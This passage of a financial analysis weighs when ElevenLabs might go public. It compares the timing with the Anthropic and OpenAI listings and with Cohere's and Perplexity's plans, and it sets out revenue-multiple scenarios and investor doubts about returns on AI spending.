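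OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. If Anthropic's staff and early investors agreed to the usual 180-day lock-up, they could start selling in mid-May, so both companies' shares might reach the market at about the same time. ElevenLabs should list after that. By then, both companies could have been publishing quarterly results for more than a year, which would give ElevenLabs' bankers much better evidence than two weeks of Anthropic's share price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) already treats Anthropic as a benchmark for OpenAI.

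Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, said at the 2025 Bloomberg Tech event in London that the company hoped to list "soon". He thought investors would welcome a company that did nothing but AI, since they could otherwise invest in the technology only through giants like Amazon and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rival Cohere Looking to IPO ‘Soon,’ CEO Gomez Says* (2025). His remark is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of Cohere's current plans, and Anthropic's listing has since weakened his argument. ElevenLabs could still offer investors a rare chance to buy shares in a large company that specialises in voice.

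Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, plans to go public in 2028, whereas Staniszewski spoke only of ElevenLabs starting to prepare that year. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told CNBC in June that the plan would hold however the Anthropic and OpenAI listings went, as reported in PYMNTS's *Perplexity CEO Cheers OpenAI/Anthropic Listings, Plans 2028 IPO*. He added that there would be "ripple effects" if the larger listings went badly, so he seems a little optimistic about Perplexity's independence from them. Perplexity could keep to its date regardless, but its share price would still depend partly on how other AI companies' shares were doing. If it does list in 2028, ElevenLabs will be able to see how investors treat a specialist of roughly its own generation before committing itself.

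### Doubts about returns on AI spending

According to Dina, when Bloomberg reported Staniszewski's remark in November, it noted that investors were questioning the returns on AI spending and that these doubts had weighed on share prices. Investors worry that companies are borrowing and spending heavily on data centres before they know whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, linked the November sell-off to concerns about valuations and this spending.

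OpenAI's trouble raising private money supports the doubts. So does Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which was below the $2 trillion some had expected earlier. That shortfall makes its pricing above the official range less impressive. Tangermann also points to political risk, because lawmakers who campaigned against data centres are about to take control of Congress.

On the other side, Tangermann reports that Anthropic's revenue, which is money customers spent, grew twelvefold in 2025. The enlarged offering and the share price's recovery are weaker evidence, because they show only that investors were willing to fund the next stage of spending, which they might also have done in a bubble. The recovery took six trading days, too short a time to learn much about the returns on a data centre. 快科技 attributes part of the recovery to news that Anthropic and other technology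 companies had backed a new American encryption standard.

ElevenLabs is less exposed to this problem than the companies that build data centres. It trains comparatively small models, and its customers can check whether they get a return. A shop that replaces call-centre workers with an agent saves money from the first month, provided the agent handles calls well enough. But fund managers who want to own less AI may sell all their AI shares, as the fall on 24 November suggests. ElevenLabs would need several quarters of audited profits to persuade investors to treat it differently.

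### How the market could move the date

The table shows when ElevenLabs' business would be large enough to justify its September valuation, or the $33 billion under discussion for early 2027, at different multiples. The earlier date in each pair assumes that ARR grows by $45 million a month from $700 million in late November 2026, and the later date assumes $20 million a month. If ARR had already reached $600 million by the end of June, it grew by about $45 million a month in the first half of 2026 and by about $20 million a month from June to November. If it reached $600 million only in September, it has grown by about $45 million a month since then.

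| Revenue multiple | Worth $22 billion (calculated) | Worth $33 billion (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | December 2026 to January 2027 | August 2027 to July 2028 |
| 20 | August 2027 to July 2028 | August 2028 to November 2030 |
| 13, as for Nuance | September 2028 to January 2031 | April 2030 to July 2034 |

In a strong market, with listed AI companies of similar growth trading at 30 times revenue or more, the need to prepare would hold ElevenLabs back more than price would. If OpenAI's listing went well in the spring of 2027 and ElevenLabs began preparing that July, it could list between the spring and the end of 2028 on Gibson Dunn's timetable. It would probably still count as an emerging growth company then, so it would need one fewer year of audited accounts.

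Staniszewski might resist the temptation to list early even in a strong market. A company that lists at a high multiple has to justify it with growth while public investors watch, and Tandowsky, the finance chief, saw at Adyen what happens when such a company disappoints them. But waiting would also be harder in a strong market, because investors would be offering good prices and Perplexity might list first, taking the attention that goes to the first specialist AI company of its size to do so.

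A weak market could delay the listing. At 13 times revenue, ElevenLabs might need until 2030 or later to be worth $33 billion, even at the faster rate of growth. It could finish preparing by March 2029 as planned, then keep its accounts up to date while it waited for prices to recover. The wait could be long, since the number of American IPOs was still far below its 2021 level two years after the slump of 2022. Being IPO-ready would then be worth the cost, because a company with audited accounts can list within months once prices improve, while companies that haven't prepared would take longer.

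The pressure to list would build during such a wait, as the earliest venture funds to invest neared the end of their terms. ElevenLabs could list at a valuation below its last private one, as Square did, or sell itself to a larger company, as Nuance did. A buyer with its own data centres and customers might pay more than nervous stock market investors would.

The third possibility is already under discussion. A private round in early 2027 would give ElevenLabs enough cash to wait out a bad year, and if the round included existing shares, staff and early investors could also sell some of theirs. Stanciuc suggests that Anthropic's IPO may have made investors more eager, because it brought the company's early backers huge gains. Investors who bought Anthropic shares privately in May paid a price that valued the company at $965 billion. Allowing for the new shares sold since, they were ahead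 by roughly 40% at the IPO price and still ahead at November's low. That low came on 25 November, the day Bloomberg reported the ElevenLabs talks, so a bad week for AI shares had not driven away the investors in those talks.

A longer slump in AI shares might change the timing. Private investors price a company by what they expect to sell it for later, so a fall in listed shares eventually lowers what they will pay. But ElevenLabs is asking for hundreds of millions of dollars, while OpenAI wanted tens of billions, and ElevenLabs would need only a few willing buyers. The better argument for taking the money early is that it is on offer now and might not be in 2028.

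The valuation in a new funding round would matter more than the amount raised. At 20 times revenue and the slower rate of growth, ElevenLabs could list at a valuation of at least $22 billion in July 2028, but would have to wait until November 2030 to list at $33 billion or more. Raising money at $33 billion would remove the need to list soon, but it would also make it harder to list on schedule without accepting a lower valuation.
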